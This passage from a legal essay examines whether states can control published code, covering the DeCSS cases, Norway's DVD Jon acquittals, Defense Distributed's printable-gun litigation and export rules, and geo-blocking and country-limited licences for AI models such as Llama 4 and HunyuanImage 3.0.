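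The California Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002). Due process requires a defendant to have some connection with the state where he is sued. The majority held that foreseeing harm in California was not enough, and that Pavlovich had to have aimed his conduct at the state. His project's site only displayed information, and there was no evidence that any Californian had ever visited it. If foreseeable harm were enough, the majority said, a student in Australia who gave classmates a program for backing up software could be sued in California.

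The dissenting judges thought Pavlovich had in effect targeted California, since he had set out to defeat a technology on which two of its industries relied. They also saw an advantage in one court dealing with all the defendants. The association had found copies of DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries. Under the majority's rule, it might have to pursue the owners of those pages one by one, wherever they lived.

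The majority left open whether Pavlovich had acted lawfully. They wrote that he "may still face the music—just not in California", which FindLaw pointed out meant Texas or Indiana. The ruling was narrow, because a site that did business with Californians or otherwise targeted them might have given the court jurisdiction. But it shows that a file can be available in a place whose courts have no power over the person who posted it. A court would have even more difficulty with someone in a country that did not forbid the posting.

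### Bunner and the secret that was already out

Andrew Bunner, another defendant in the California suit, had posted DeCSS because he thought it would help Linux users. In January 2000 a trial judge ordered him and others to stop disclosing it. Unlike Kaplan, this judge refused to ban links, calling such an order "overbroad and extremely burdensome".

Bunner appealed, and in November 2001 a state appeals court overturned the injunction as a prior restraint. The California Supreme Court disagreed in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). It accepted that the First Amendment covers code, but held that a court can restrain someone from publishing a trade secret that he knows, or should know, others obtained improperly. The order protected the association's property and had nothing to do with Bunner's opinions. The judges also thought the technical details of CSS contributed nothing to public debate,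 since Bunner could criticise the industry without disclosing them.

The California Supreme Court's ruling depended on the assumption that the trial judge's findings were correct, including his finding that CSS was still a secret after it appeared on the internet. The court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the evidence supported those findings. Justice Moreno, who agreed with the result, described the court's holding as narrow: the First Amendment does not categorically forbid preliminary injunctions against publishing trade secrets.

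In *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal found the association's evidence weak. Online news magazines had been telling readers where to get DeCSS since early November 1999, and hundreds of sites had the program by the time the association sued. The association could not show when Bunner had posted the program, so he might only have repeated what was already public. The court concluded that an injunction cannot protect a secret "if there is no secret left to protect", and that this one restrained Bunner's speech without good reason.

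In the California case, publication did end legal control of the code. Kaplan and the California judges both quoted a sentence from a 1995 ruling in which a judge said he was troubled that any internet user could destroy valuable intellectual property by posting it. Kaplan cited it as a reason to issue an injunction. The California judges shared the concern but could not act on it, because trade secret law protects information only while it remains secret. The DMCA, which Kaplan applied, protects the encryption on a film, and that encryption can still keep out people who have not found the decryption code, however many others have.

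In the 2004 decision, the judges said that a trade secret might survive an obscure or brief online posting, so an owner who acts quickly may still get an injunction. They also discussed an earlier case in which the person who first took a secret could still owe damages after publishing it. They did not make a final judgment on whether Bunner had broken the law. The association had tried to drop the case before the ruling, but the judges went ahead because the same issues could arise again.

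### Two acquittals in Norway

Johansen testified at Corley's trial in New York but was not a defendant. American film companies and the DVD association had reported him to Økokrim, Norway's economic crime unit, in January 2000, according to the Oslo City Court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003). Prosecutors charged him under a section of the criminal code that makes it a crime to break a security measure and gain unlawful access to data, as Rieber-Mohn (2004) explains in *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case*. They asked for a suspended 90-day jail sentence, a fine and the confiscation of his computer equipment.

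The trial court acquitted him in January 2003. The presiding judge, Irene Sogn, said that nobody could be convicted of breaking into his own property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teen Cleared in DVD Piracy Case*. An appeals court acquitted him again that December. Økokrim decided not to take the case to Norway's Supreme Court, according to *Norway* (2004) by EDRi, a European digital rights group.

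Corley's lawyers had similarly argued in New York that anyone who buys a DVD has the copyright owner's permission to watch it, and so may decrypt it to watch it on Linux. The Second Circuit replied that permission to watch a film does not include permission to decrypt it. The two countries reached different answers mainly because their laws prohibited different acts. Norwegian prosecutors had to use a law against breaking into data, so it mattered that Johansen was entitled to watch the films. A viewer's right to watch hardly mattered in New York, where the studios sued under a law against supplying the decryption tool.

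CDRinfo's *Norwegian Court again acquits 'DVD Jon'* notes that Norway had no equivalent of the DMCA at the time. After the first acquittal, IRIS, a European legal newsletter, warned that the result might have been different under newer Norwegian legislation, and that a European Union directive with rules on circumvention tools made the precedent's value hard to judge. The DMCA implemented an international treaty that required its members to protect digital locks. States can therefore agree on common rules to reduce the number of places where it is lawful to publish a program, but this takes years, and a file can spread within minutes.

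### What an order against one publisher can achieve

Corley's lawyers argued that an injunction would be futile because DeCSS was already widely available, and compared it to locking the barn door after the horse has gone. Kaplan admitted the point troubled him but gave two answers.

The first was that if wide copying were a defence, anyone who expected an injunction would have a good reason to spread the file as quickly as possible. In July 1999, a commenter on Slashdot, a news site for programmers, had already recommended spreading earlier CSS code "as widely as possible" before lawyers could intervene. *Bunner* later showed that this tactic can succeed when the legal claim depends on secrecy.

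Kaplan's second answer was that an injunction concerns the conduct of a particular person. A court can stop someone who threatens to burn a pasture even if a wildfire is already heading towards it. Corley ran a popular website, and each day he offered DeCSS there, someone new might get it. The final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York therefore applied to Corley, his company and the people who worked for them, and did not require anyone else to delete a copy.

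The view that states can regulate working code depends on this distinction. A court can validly order a person to stop distributing a program even if it cannot remove the program from the world and most copies remain. Judge Richey had reasoned in much the same way about Karn's diskette.

Critics can fairly call such orders symbolic. By January 2004, DeCSS was only one of many programs that could break CSS, according to the Associated Press' *Norwegian Police Won't Appeal Acquittal Of 'DVD Jon'*. The New York order also left the underlying ideas in circulation. The preliminary injunction covered only the code, but David Touretzky, a computer scientist, showed at the trial that a description in ordinary English could convey the same method. Kaplan found the demonstration convincing, but he observed that it could mean the order was too narrow just as easily as too broad. Touretzky's argument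 is therefore risky, because a judge might respond by restricting the description as well.

Defenders of the orders reply that a ban keeps a tool out of lawful commerce. A court can find a reputable company, which also has assets to lose, so a ban is likely to affect its products even when hobbyists ignore it. Hundreds of manufacturers had taken CSS licences that barred them from selling players that copied films. They would have had much less reason to accept that condition if a competitor could lawfully sell players containing DeCSS. Linux users could also expect a lawful alternative, since two licensed companies were planning Linux players by the time of the trial.

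This is a good reply, but it supports a smaller aim than the studios had. They wanted to stop piracy, and one person with DeCSS can produce an unlocked film that thousands of others can copy without using the program. Kaplan had relied on that danger to justify the ban. Keeping DeCSS out of shops could limit how many people unlocked their own discs and preserve the market for licensed players, but it could do much less about films that someone had already unlocked.

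## Gun files and the borders applied to one website

Eric Corley lost in New York because he had broken a law on digital locks, regardless of where his readers lived. In the dispute over printable guns, location has mattered from the start. Defense Distributed is the Texas company that published a design for a plastic pistol. Federal officials have tried since 2013 to stop it from giving its files to foreigners, and New Jersey has tried since 2018 to stop it from giving them to most people in the state. The company now runs a single website that applies both restrictions.

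Two federal appeals courts have heard the company's free speech claims, but neither has decided whether gun files are speech. Campaigners on each side nevertheless talk as though the courts had settled the question.

### The State Department's demand

Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed and put its pistol design online for anyone to download. Within months, in 2013, the State Department told the company that it was violating arms export rules and had to take the files down, according to The Washington Times (2016). The company complied. Officials treated posting a file online as an export, as they had with encryption in the 1990s.

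Wilson emailed Josh Blackman in December 2014, Blackman (2020) recalls in *The Right to Code and Share Arms*. Blackman, a law professor, had written about whether the government could ban the sharing of gun files. In May 2015 the company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department, arguing that it had imposed a prior restraint. EFF and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported them. In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep't of State*, Cato objected that the department was restricting what the company could tell other Americans, although the department's own guidance treated that as protected speech.

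The company wanted a preliminary injunction, an order that would let it post files while the case continued. *The Right to Share Arms?* sets out the four things an applicant must show:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it faces irreparable harm without the order;
- that harm outweighs the harm the order would do to the other side;
- the order would not damage the public interest.

The trial judge refused the injunction, finding that the public interest in national security outweighed the company's interest in its constitutional rights. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, affirmed by a divided vote. It relied on the last two conditions and did not decide whether the company was likely to win (summary in Justia, *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dept. of State*, 2016).

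The judges weighed the company's temporary loss of rights if they wrongly refused the injunction against the harm if they wrongly granted it. The company could then post as many files as it liked, and these would stay online "essentially forever" on foreign websites, according to the opinion as quoted in 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin* (2016). The Fifth Circuit, like Judge Kaplan in the DVD case, treated the permanence of posted files as a reason to act before publication, whereas people who think publication ends control usually cite it as a reason for the state to give up.

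The majority did not really reach the merits, as Export Law Blog's *If It Were Real, It Wouldn't Be "Deemed"* (2016) noted, so the title of Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren't Free Speech, Court Rules* overstated the decision. In March 2017 the Fifth Circuit (2017) declined to rehear the case before all its judges, though five of them voted to do so. A dissent, reproduced in Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States*, criticized the panel for skipping the constitutional question and relying on a "mere assertion" of national security.

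The dissent had a point, because nearly anything someone posts online may stay there forever, and the panel's comparison would therefore favour the government in almost any dispute about publishing a file. If a court also declines to consider who is likely to win, the publisher has little chance at this stage, even if the government's case is weak.

### A settlement that the states blocked

The State Department settled in July 2018, before any court had ruled on the merits. According to Everytown (2020), a gun-control group, the department agreed to exempt the company's library of designs from its Munitions List so that any "United States person" could access and discuss them. Two months earlier, the government had proposed moving most ordinary guns from that list to the Commerce Department's, whose export controls normally stop applying to information once it is published. Both steps seemed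 about to let the company publish its designs.

Several states went to court to stop it. Blackman's *Defense Distributed Litigation* lists papers filed in four courts between July 29 and July 31, in disputes with Washington State, New Jersey and Pennsylvania and in the company's Texas suit against New Jersey's attorney general. On July 31 a federal judge in Seattle temporarily blocked the settlement. In November 2019 he set the exemption aside because the State Department had not given Congress the required notice or adequately explained why it had changed its mind.

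The states worried less about foreign policy than about their own residents printing guns that the police could not trace. Export rules do not stop one American from giving a file to another. But anyone in the world can download from an open website, so a rule against exporting the file also keeps it off the open web for Americans. The states were suing to preserve this side effect, which the Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* had counted against the encryption controls.

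The government finalized the transfer to Commerce in January 2020 anyway, and the states sued again. Three days before the new rules took effect in March, another judge in Seattle ordered the State Department to keep printable-gun files on the Munitions List. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions about the list. A court had applied the same bar 25 years earlier to reject Phil Karn's attempt to get his diskette off the list. The gun files passed to Commerce on May 26, 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

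### The rule for gun files on the internet

The states lost in the Ninth Circuit, but they had already obtained much of what they wanted. Commerce had originally proposed to treat gun files like other software, which would have freed them from export control once they were posted publicly. Many of the nearly 3,000 comments it received on the proposed transfer of guns objected to this. The final version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), added an exception to the definition of published software.

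The exception is 15 CFR 734.7(c). Under the eCFR text, software or technology for producing a gun remains under export control when someone posts it online in an electronic format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. The paragraph covers only files for a complete gun or for its frame or receiver, the main part that US law treats as a gun in itself.

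According to BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), anyone who wants to post such a file needs a licence first. BIS's policy is to refuse these licences, because a file on the open internet is available in embargoed countries and to people barred from receiving US exports. Someone who posts without a licence risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS says the rule still applies however long ago someone first posted the file and however many people have downloaded it. Even if BIS licensed one publisher, anyone else who wanted to repost the file would need a separate licence.

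This directly rejects, in law, the idea that publication ends control. Commerce claims the power to punish the next person who posts a copy, without claiming that it can retrieve the existing ones.

A publisher that knows who is downloading its file can avoid this rule. BIS presumes that a posted file is going to the whole world unless the publisher knows that everyone downloading it is in the United States or Canada, is not a national of any third country, and is not on a list of banned recipients. BIS also accepts US permanent residents and some refugees. The publisher must take steps to confirm that visitors qualify, beyond asking them to declare it.

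A site that restricts who may download a file still has to follow the ordinary export rules, because the file may not count as published and unpublished software gets no exemption. BIS rules therefore apply whether a site is open or restricted. The restricted site can serve Americans without a licence but would need one to send the same file to a customer in Germany. BIS adds that publishers cannot avoid the rule by posting a file in parts or by advertising it online and emailing it to foreigners.

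Commerce cited free speech as its reason for drawing the paragraph so narrowly. It described machine-ready files as "functional in nature" and said limits on spreading them do not violate the First Amendment. The rule leaves people free to discuss gun designs and to publish books and magazines about them. Americans inside the United States may also hand or mail one another the machine-ready files. The rule resembles the State Department's treatment of Karn, who could export encryption code in a book but not on a disk.

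Some commenters argued that such a rule was pointless because books, videos and websites already explain how guns work. Commerce agreed that this information is often widely available and conceded that printed guns have little military value. But it feared that foreign criminals and armed groups could use the files to make weapons without any government knowing. It was concerned about the "easy and untraceable distribution" that the internet allows, a problem it did not see with parcels.

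A file that drives a machine also requires less of its user than a book does, so the rule is not useless just because books exist. Commerce's answer is weaker against copies of the same files on foreign websites. It did not estimate how many people the rule would stop from getting a copy, and it may have had no way to do so. BIS has nonetheless kept the policy. In 2025 it reversed most of its 2024 changes to gun export rules, but the paragraph on posted files was still in force in August 2026.

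### New Jersey draws its own border

Export law does little to help a U.S. state keep gun files from its own residents, because BIS has no authority over what one American sends another within the country, as it says repeatedly in its rule. New Jersey acted without waiting for the federal government.

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable-gun files "for use by New Jersey residents" by August 1, or he would sue. He relied on the state's general law of public nuisance and negligence, arguing that people could use the files to make untraceable guns and assault weapons that New Jersey bans. He also urged the company's internet providers to drop it as a customer, according to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which Blackman and Flores (2026) wrote as the company's lawyers.

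Defense Distributed had taken the files off its website by July 31. From August to November it took orders online and mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards. This slowed distribution, but it let the company know from the mailing address which state each order was going to.

In November the New Jersey legislature passed its law against distributing printable-gun code to unlicensed people in the state. The law also covers offline distribution, so mailing a drive containing the code to an unlicensed customer in Newark became a crime. Advertising, displaying or offering a file counts as distributing it, even for free, and so does agreeing or attempting to distribute it. A violation is a second-degree crime, which normally carries five to ten years in prison.

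The company's lawyers say that the state wrote the law with one publisher in mind. They report that at the signing ceremony the attorney general mentioned Wilson and his supporters by name and warned that "we will come after you". If a court finds that the First Amendment covers the files, that remark could help the company, because judges are more suspicious of a law when officials seem to have aimed it at a particular speaker.

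The federal and state rules overlap, but they are meant to keep the files from different groups of people, and they give publishers different ways to comply.

| | Federal rule, 15 CFR 734.7(c) | New Jersey's 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who should not get the files | People outside the United States and Canada, and most foreigners inside them | People in New Jersey without a manufacturer's registration or licence |
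| What the publisher may not do | Post the files on the open internet without a federal licence | Distribute the files to those people by any means |
| Which files | Machine-ready files for a complete gun, frame or receiver | Digital models for printing a gun, receiver, magazine or other component |
| How to keep publishing | Check each visitor's location and nationality | Turn away unlicensed people in New Jersey |

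Since 2020 Defense Distributed has again offered files online, but only to visitors who pass its screening. It sends each file by encrypted transfer and refuses everyone outside the United States and anyone living or located in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. Access to the website therefore depends on both the national border and New Jersey's, wherever the company's server is.

The screening does not match the law exactly. New Jersey exempts people who hold a manufacturer's registration or licence under its own statute, which is not the same as a federal firearms licence. The site turns away Canadians, whom the federal rule would allow. A visitor's location also does not determine whether federal rules allow access, because a French student in Ohio is still a foreigner under the export rules.

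New Jersey has obtained more from Defense Distributed than the Californian plaintiffs in the DVD case obtained from Matthew Pavlovich, who was also in Texas. The threat of prosecution led the company to change how it publishes before any court had ruled on the law. The company is still free to serve unlicensed people in most other states, so obeying is much less of a burden than shutting down would be. A publisher with no assets or reputation in the United States might have ignored the threat.

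### Eight years of argument over where to hear the case

Defense Distributed sued New Jersey's attorney general in Texas in July 2018. A judge there dismissed the suit because he thought he lacked jurisdiction over the attorney general, and the company sued again in New Jersey. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit revived the Texas suit, holding that the attorney general had deliberately directed his enforcement efforts at Texas. Under this reasoning, a state official who sends legal threats into another state may have to defend them in court there. In *Pavlovich*, similar reasoning led to the opposite result, and a Californian court had no jurisdiction over a Texan because he had not aimed his conduct at California.

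The Texas trial judge transferred the claims to New Jersey in April 2021. The company appealed but did not ask him to delay the transfer. By the time the Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that he should have kept the claims, they were already in New Jersey, and the Texas court could only ask for them back. The New Jersey trial court refused three times, and the Third Circuit found that it was entitled to.

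The choice of court could affect the result. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, an article on a gun-rights website, suggests that the Fifth Circuit might follow *Junger* and treat the files as speech. The court could do so, but *Junger* is a Sixth Circuit decision and does not bind judges in Texas. The Fifth Circuit denied the same company relief in 2016, though in a dispute with the federal government.

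### The Third Circuit's test for code

The New Jersey trial court dismissed the company's claims in September 2023 because the complaint did not explain what the company's files express. The judge offered the company a chance to add the missing facts, but it declined and appealed. It argued that the First Amendment covers all code and that its complaint was good enough under any test.

The Third Circuit concluded that *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* did not support a general rule that code is speech. It rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to musical scores in *Junger*, reasoning that playing or composing music is always expressive, whereas some code only makes a machine do something. The judges added that if all code were automatically protected, it would be hard to explain why the state may ban the distribution of destructive computer viruses.

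The company also argued that its files are speech because they contain information. The judges thought the files were more like navigation charts than a book about mushrooms. Courts have treated the book as expression, but they have treated charts as technical products, like compasses, because users rely on them instead of engaging with their ideas.

The chart comparison is weaker than it appears in the opinion. In the mushroom case, readers who had eaten poisonous mushrooms sued the publisher for damages. New Jersey objects to the gun files because they work, and a court can let an injured pilot sue a chart maker over a dangerous error without accepting that the state can ban the publication of accurate charts.

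The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. To decide whether particular code is covered, a court should look at five considerations:

- **The technical nature of the code**, such as whether it is source code or object code.
- **How people use it in context**, including how its writer or user interacts with it.
- **Who is communicating with whom**, for instance a programmer with another person, or a person with a machine.
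- **The purpose of the code**, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea, or both.
- **What the code communicates**, if it communicates anything.

The judges did not say how to weigh the considerations or what happens when they conflict. They also did not apply the test to the company's files, because they found two gaps in the complaint.

The complaint did not show which files New Jersey's law restricted. The company had grouped printable designs with documents that the state does not restrict, such as text files about federal gun laws. It also said too little about what the restricted files communicate. It called them an important expression of "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", but the judges said this was a conclusion that needed supporting facts.

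The company did claim, more specifically, that its files "do not self-execute" and are "mere information stores", since a user needs other software, equipment and judgement to make anything. Commerce had called machine-ready files functional because they can cause a machine to produce a gun. Both descriptions can be true of the same file. Whether a court treats it as a blueprint or as part of the machine may depend on how much the user still has to do, which a fuller complaint could have explained.

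The company also argued that the words "may be used" in the New Jersey statute were too vague, since one programmer can use a file that is useless to another. The judges rejected this, saying that the law applies to particular kinds of digital file that can program a printer to make a gun, and that juries decide such technical questions every day. They refused to consider the company's argument that the state's ban on unlicensed gun printing violates the right to bear arms, because nobody in the case said that the law had stopped them from printing a gun.

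The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun designs are speech, how strictly courts should review the law if they are, or whether the law is an unlawful prior restraint. It also did not decide whether one state may set conditions for a website that serves the whole country. The company had objected to this in the trial court under the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden interstate trade, but it did not pursue the objection in this appeal.

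Both sides described the ruling in their own favor. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026) overstates the ruling, because the judges rejected the claim that the law was too vague but never decided whether it violates the First Amendment. The Second Amendment Foundation, the company's co-plaintiff, said in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. That fairly describes why this complaint failed, but the court also adopted a new rule that other publishers of code will have to satisfy. According to Courthouse News, Wilson denied that he had failed to make a First Amendment case and called the ruling a "purposeful evasion of the question".

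### The petition to the Supreme Court

In April 2026, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case. In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court to take it (No. 26-184). They want the Court to decide whether New Jersey could keep the case after the Fifth Circuit ruled that it belonged in Texas, and whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" without further proof that the code is expressive.

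On the second point, the petitioners argue that the Third Circuit considered the function of code too early. They say that under *Junger*, a court should first accept that code conveying information is speech, and then ask whether its function justifies the restriction. They compare code with threats and incitement, which can do real harm. Judges still start by treating these as speech, and then ask when the Constitution allows the state to punish them.

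They also object on practical grounds that the Third Circuit's test requires a publisher to explain the technical nature, users, purpose and message of its code before either side has had to produce evidence. With an unfamiliar technology, this may take an expert. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida called its approach persuasive and refused temporary relief in another case because the court filings lacked the facts needed to apply the test.

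The courts do disagree, since the Third Circuit openly rejected part of *Junger*. But the petitioners assume in their question that the code is "communicative," which they have not established. The Third Circuit dismissed their complaint because it included too little about what the files communicate. Peter Junger, by contrast, had written his programs to show students how computers work, so the Sixth Circuit could see whom he was addressing and why.

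The petitioners say that the lack of detailed facts makes the case a clean way to settle the legal rule. That lack could equally give the justices a reason to wait for a publisher who has explained its code properly. The company might have avoided this problem by accepting the trial judge's offer, but that would have reduced its chance of winning a rule that covers code in general.

New Jersey told the Supreme Court that it would not respond to the petition, but on September 24 the Court asked it to. Edwards points out that a single justice can prompt such a request. After an extension, the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). As of early December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

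If the Supreme Court refuses the case, the Third Circuit's test will remain binding on federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. If it takes the case and adopts the *Junger* approach, New Jersey's law will not automatically be struck down. The petitioners ask the justices to leave the remaining free speech questions to the lower courts. New Jersey could still argue there that its law restricts what the files do, as the film studios argued successfully in *Corley*.

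## Download checks, licence terms and the view that releases can be limited by country

Defense Distributed turns visitors away by location because federal and New Jersey law would punish it for serving them. Some AI developers set national limits that no government ordered. Meta does not license some of its Llama models to European companies. In 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent released an image generator that people may use anywhere except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

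The best argument for allowing releases to be limited by country is that otherwise the strictest country would decide what everyone else can read or run. The Dutch Supreme Court raised this concern in a dispute over Anne Frank's diary. It reasoned that if publishers were liable whenever someone got around their blocks, nobody could put a work online if it was still under copyright in even one EU country and the owner objected. A publisher that can limit a release by country can obey the strict country's law and still serve the others.

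A publisher can try to limit a release by country by posting a notice, asking visitors to declare where they are, checking their network addresses, or releasing the file only to accounts whose owners it has identified. It can also write the limit into the licence, which doesn't prevent downloads but still applies afterwards. Critics object that a visitor can lie on a form or connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another country, and that anyone who has the file can repost it. Supporters reply that the law often requires only a reasonable effort.

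### Forms and browsers in the 1990s

From 1994 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) distributed PGP, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, to people in the United States and Canada. Anyone who wanted the program first had to answer questions about their citizenship or residence and promise to obey the export rules. MIT gave the file's location to those who answered correctly, and kept changing it so that nobody could pass on a lasting link.

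The questions on MIT's form had a legal purpose, even though a visitor could lie. FindLaw's *United States Export Controls And The Internet* describes a duty of due diligence under which Americans had to make sure, even in domestic sales, that they were not helping a product reach an unauthorised user abroad. MIT could point to its form as evidence that it had tried. Prosecutors never charged MIT over the site, though that is weaker evidence that the form was enough than an official ruling would be.

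Netscape produced two editions of its web browser, the leading one of the mid-1990s. The edition for Americans and Canadians encrypted web traffic with 128-bit keys, while the edition for everyone else used 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key to one encrypted session in about eight days, using idle time on his institute's computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same search on a 128-bit key would have taken about 300 million billion billion times as long.

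Foreigners who got a weaker browser had less reason to look for the strong one than if they had got nothing. But the two editions shared most of their code, and an Australian programmer later released Fortify, a free program that gave the export edition full-strength encryption. Releasing a weaker edition limits access more effectively when the missing ability was never in the file.

### The precautions BIS accepts

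Commerce's 1996 encryption rules asked for precautions much like MIT's, and a revised version is still in force as 15 CFR 734.17. For one group of products, including some source code and general-purpose encryption toolkits, BIS's *Export of encryption source code and object code software* lists the kinds of precaution that can keep an internet posting from counting as an export:

- **An address check.** The system checks computers outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and refuses those with a foreign government's domain name or internet address.
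- **A notice.** The system tells everyone who requests the software that it is subject to export controls and that they can't export it without authorisation.
- **An acknowledgement.** Everyone who requests the software confirms that they understand this and that no government end user is meant to use it.

BIS accepts a click as an acknowledgement if it commits the person as firmly as a written one would.

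The 1996 address check had to establish that the requesting computer was in the United States. Today the publisher only has to keep out foreign governments, for instance by looking for addresses that contain ".gouv" or ".mil", because exporters may already send these products to private customers in most countries.

A foreign official could pass that check by downloading the software at home, but he would then have to state falsely that it was not for a government. The notice and the acknowledgement do little to stop him, but they make it hard for him to claim later that he misunderstood, and they help the publisher show that it did what was required of it. For printable guns, BIS asks for more than a visitor's statement.

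Few publishers of encryption software need these precautions now. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* explains that publicly available encryption software, such as a free app posted online, can fall outside the export regulations altogether. The list of precautions covers only encryption software. An AI company that took the same precautions for a download of model weights could cite a sensible precedent, but BIS has not promised that such a posting would not count as an export.

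### Address checks and Anne Frank's diary

A website can use a database to look up the country of each visitor's network address. Geo-blocking means refusing requests based on that country. In *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (July 2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how much legal protection geo-blocking gives a publisher.

Copyright in parts of Anne Frank's manuscripts lasts until 2037 in the Netherlands but has expired in Belgium and many other countries. In 2021 the Anne Frank Foundation in Amsterdam and two scholarly bodies published an edition of the manuscripts for free on a Belgian website. The site blocked visitors with Dutch IP addresses. Other visitors saw a list of permitted countries and had to click a box to declare that they were in one of them. They also saw a warning that a false answer could make them liable for copyright infringement.

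The Anne Frank Fund, which owns the copyright, sued because Dutch readers could reach the site with a VPN. Two Dutch courts refused its request for an interim order, finding that the publishers had made reasonable efforts to keep Dutch visitors out. The Dutch Supreme Court then asked the EU court whether the site was nonetheless communicating the manuscripts to the Dutch public, an act that only the copyright owner may authorise.

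The EU court sided with the publishers on the main point. According to its press release, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026), a block can be legally effective even if a VPN defeats it, as long as it is state of the art. If the block is not effective, the publisher, not the VPN provider, is responsible for the infringement. The Dutch courts still have to apply this to the site.

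This is the strongest precedent for limiting releases by country, since the judges accepted a barrier that they knew people could get past. It probably does not protect a publisher who relies on a declaration alone, because the judges required a technological measure that restricts access, and a green box lets in anyone willing to click it.

The ruling also balances interests in a way that suits copyright better than security. The judges noted that an effective block protects the owner's interests in the Netherlands without depriving readers in Belgium of access. An owner who loses some Dutch readers to VPNs can still sell to the rest of the market, but a government trying to keep a model from a hostile intelligence service fails if that service gets a single copy. A judge might still excuse the publisher for having tried to block access, but that would not help the government.

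Address checks are already in use for AI models. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, blocked anyone connecting from the EU from downloading the versions that process images as well as text. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the site's notice that Meta "has disallowed access to this model in the EU". The two smaller, text-only models stayed available. Like Netscape, Meta had given users abroad a lesser edition, but no simple patch could turn a small text model into a large one that handles images.

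### Verified accounts

An IP address check locates a computer, or the VPN server it connects through. It does not show the user's nationality, which export rules often depend on. To establish nationality, a publisher has to ask for a passport or something similar before releasing the file.

Anthropic could not do this in real time for its hosted models in June 2026. A publisher of weights has an easier task in one respect because it needs to check each person only once, before the download. But if it approves someone by mistake, it cannot end their access by closing an account.

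Verification also gives a publisher information about its users that an anonymous download would not. Commerce's 2000 rule let people who posted encryption source code openly plead ignorance, but a publisher with a list of names and nationalities could not easily do so, and would have to refuse anyone it could not lawfully supply. That is the purpose of the check for a company that wants to keep out certain users, but it may lead a company that mainly wants to avoid liability to ask fewer questions.

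### Whom Meta and Tencent leave out

These checks do not bind someone who gets the file from a friend, but a licence can, at least in principle. The developer lets people copy and use the model on certain terms, and anyone outside those terms has no permission.

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, individuals who live permanently in the EU and companies with their main place of business there get no rights to the multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data. Both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole release. People in the EU may still use products that contain the models.

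Meta denies a licence to European businesses but makes little attempt to keep the models themselves out of Europe. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* permits an American company to sell a product built on the models in the EU and to have its engineers in an EU office work on it. A company outside the EU keeps its licence even if it belongs to a European group, as long as its EU affiliates take no part in development or distribution.

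Tencent (2025) released HunyuanImage 3.0, a text-to-image model, under a licence that covers only a "Territory" made up of the whole world except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Licensees may redistribute the model only within the Territory, and any use outside it is "unlicensed and unauthorized".

| Situation | Llama 4 | HunyuanImage 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A company based in Lyon runs the model there | No licence | No licence |
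| A Texas company's engineers in Lyon work with the model | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A Texas company sells a product containing the model in France | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A company based in Lyon runs the model only at its own office in Brazil | No licence | Allowed |

Tencent's restriction also covers images generated with the model. Read literally, the licence forbids a designer in São Paulo from making an image with the model and showing it to a client in Paris. But Tencent states that it claims no rights in what users generate, so it could enforce this restriction only as a promise, against someone who had accepted the licence, and it seems very unlikely to try.

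No law required either company to exclude these places. In 2024 Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for withholding its multimodal models, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta still planned to release them in the United Kingdom, which has similar data protection law. The exclusion clauses protect the developer from a government, whereas the encryption and gun rules were meant to protect the public or the state from the file.

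A developer can also drop its territorial restrictions. Willison (2026) reported in *tencent/Hy3* that Tencent released Hy3, a large language model, in July 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that excludes no country. On the model's Hugging Face page, a user in the EU thanked Tencent for "removing the EU license blocks". One comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that the earlier clauses had bothered at least some Europeans who could have ignored them.

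### What an exclusion changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly a model that can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents.

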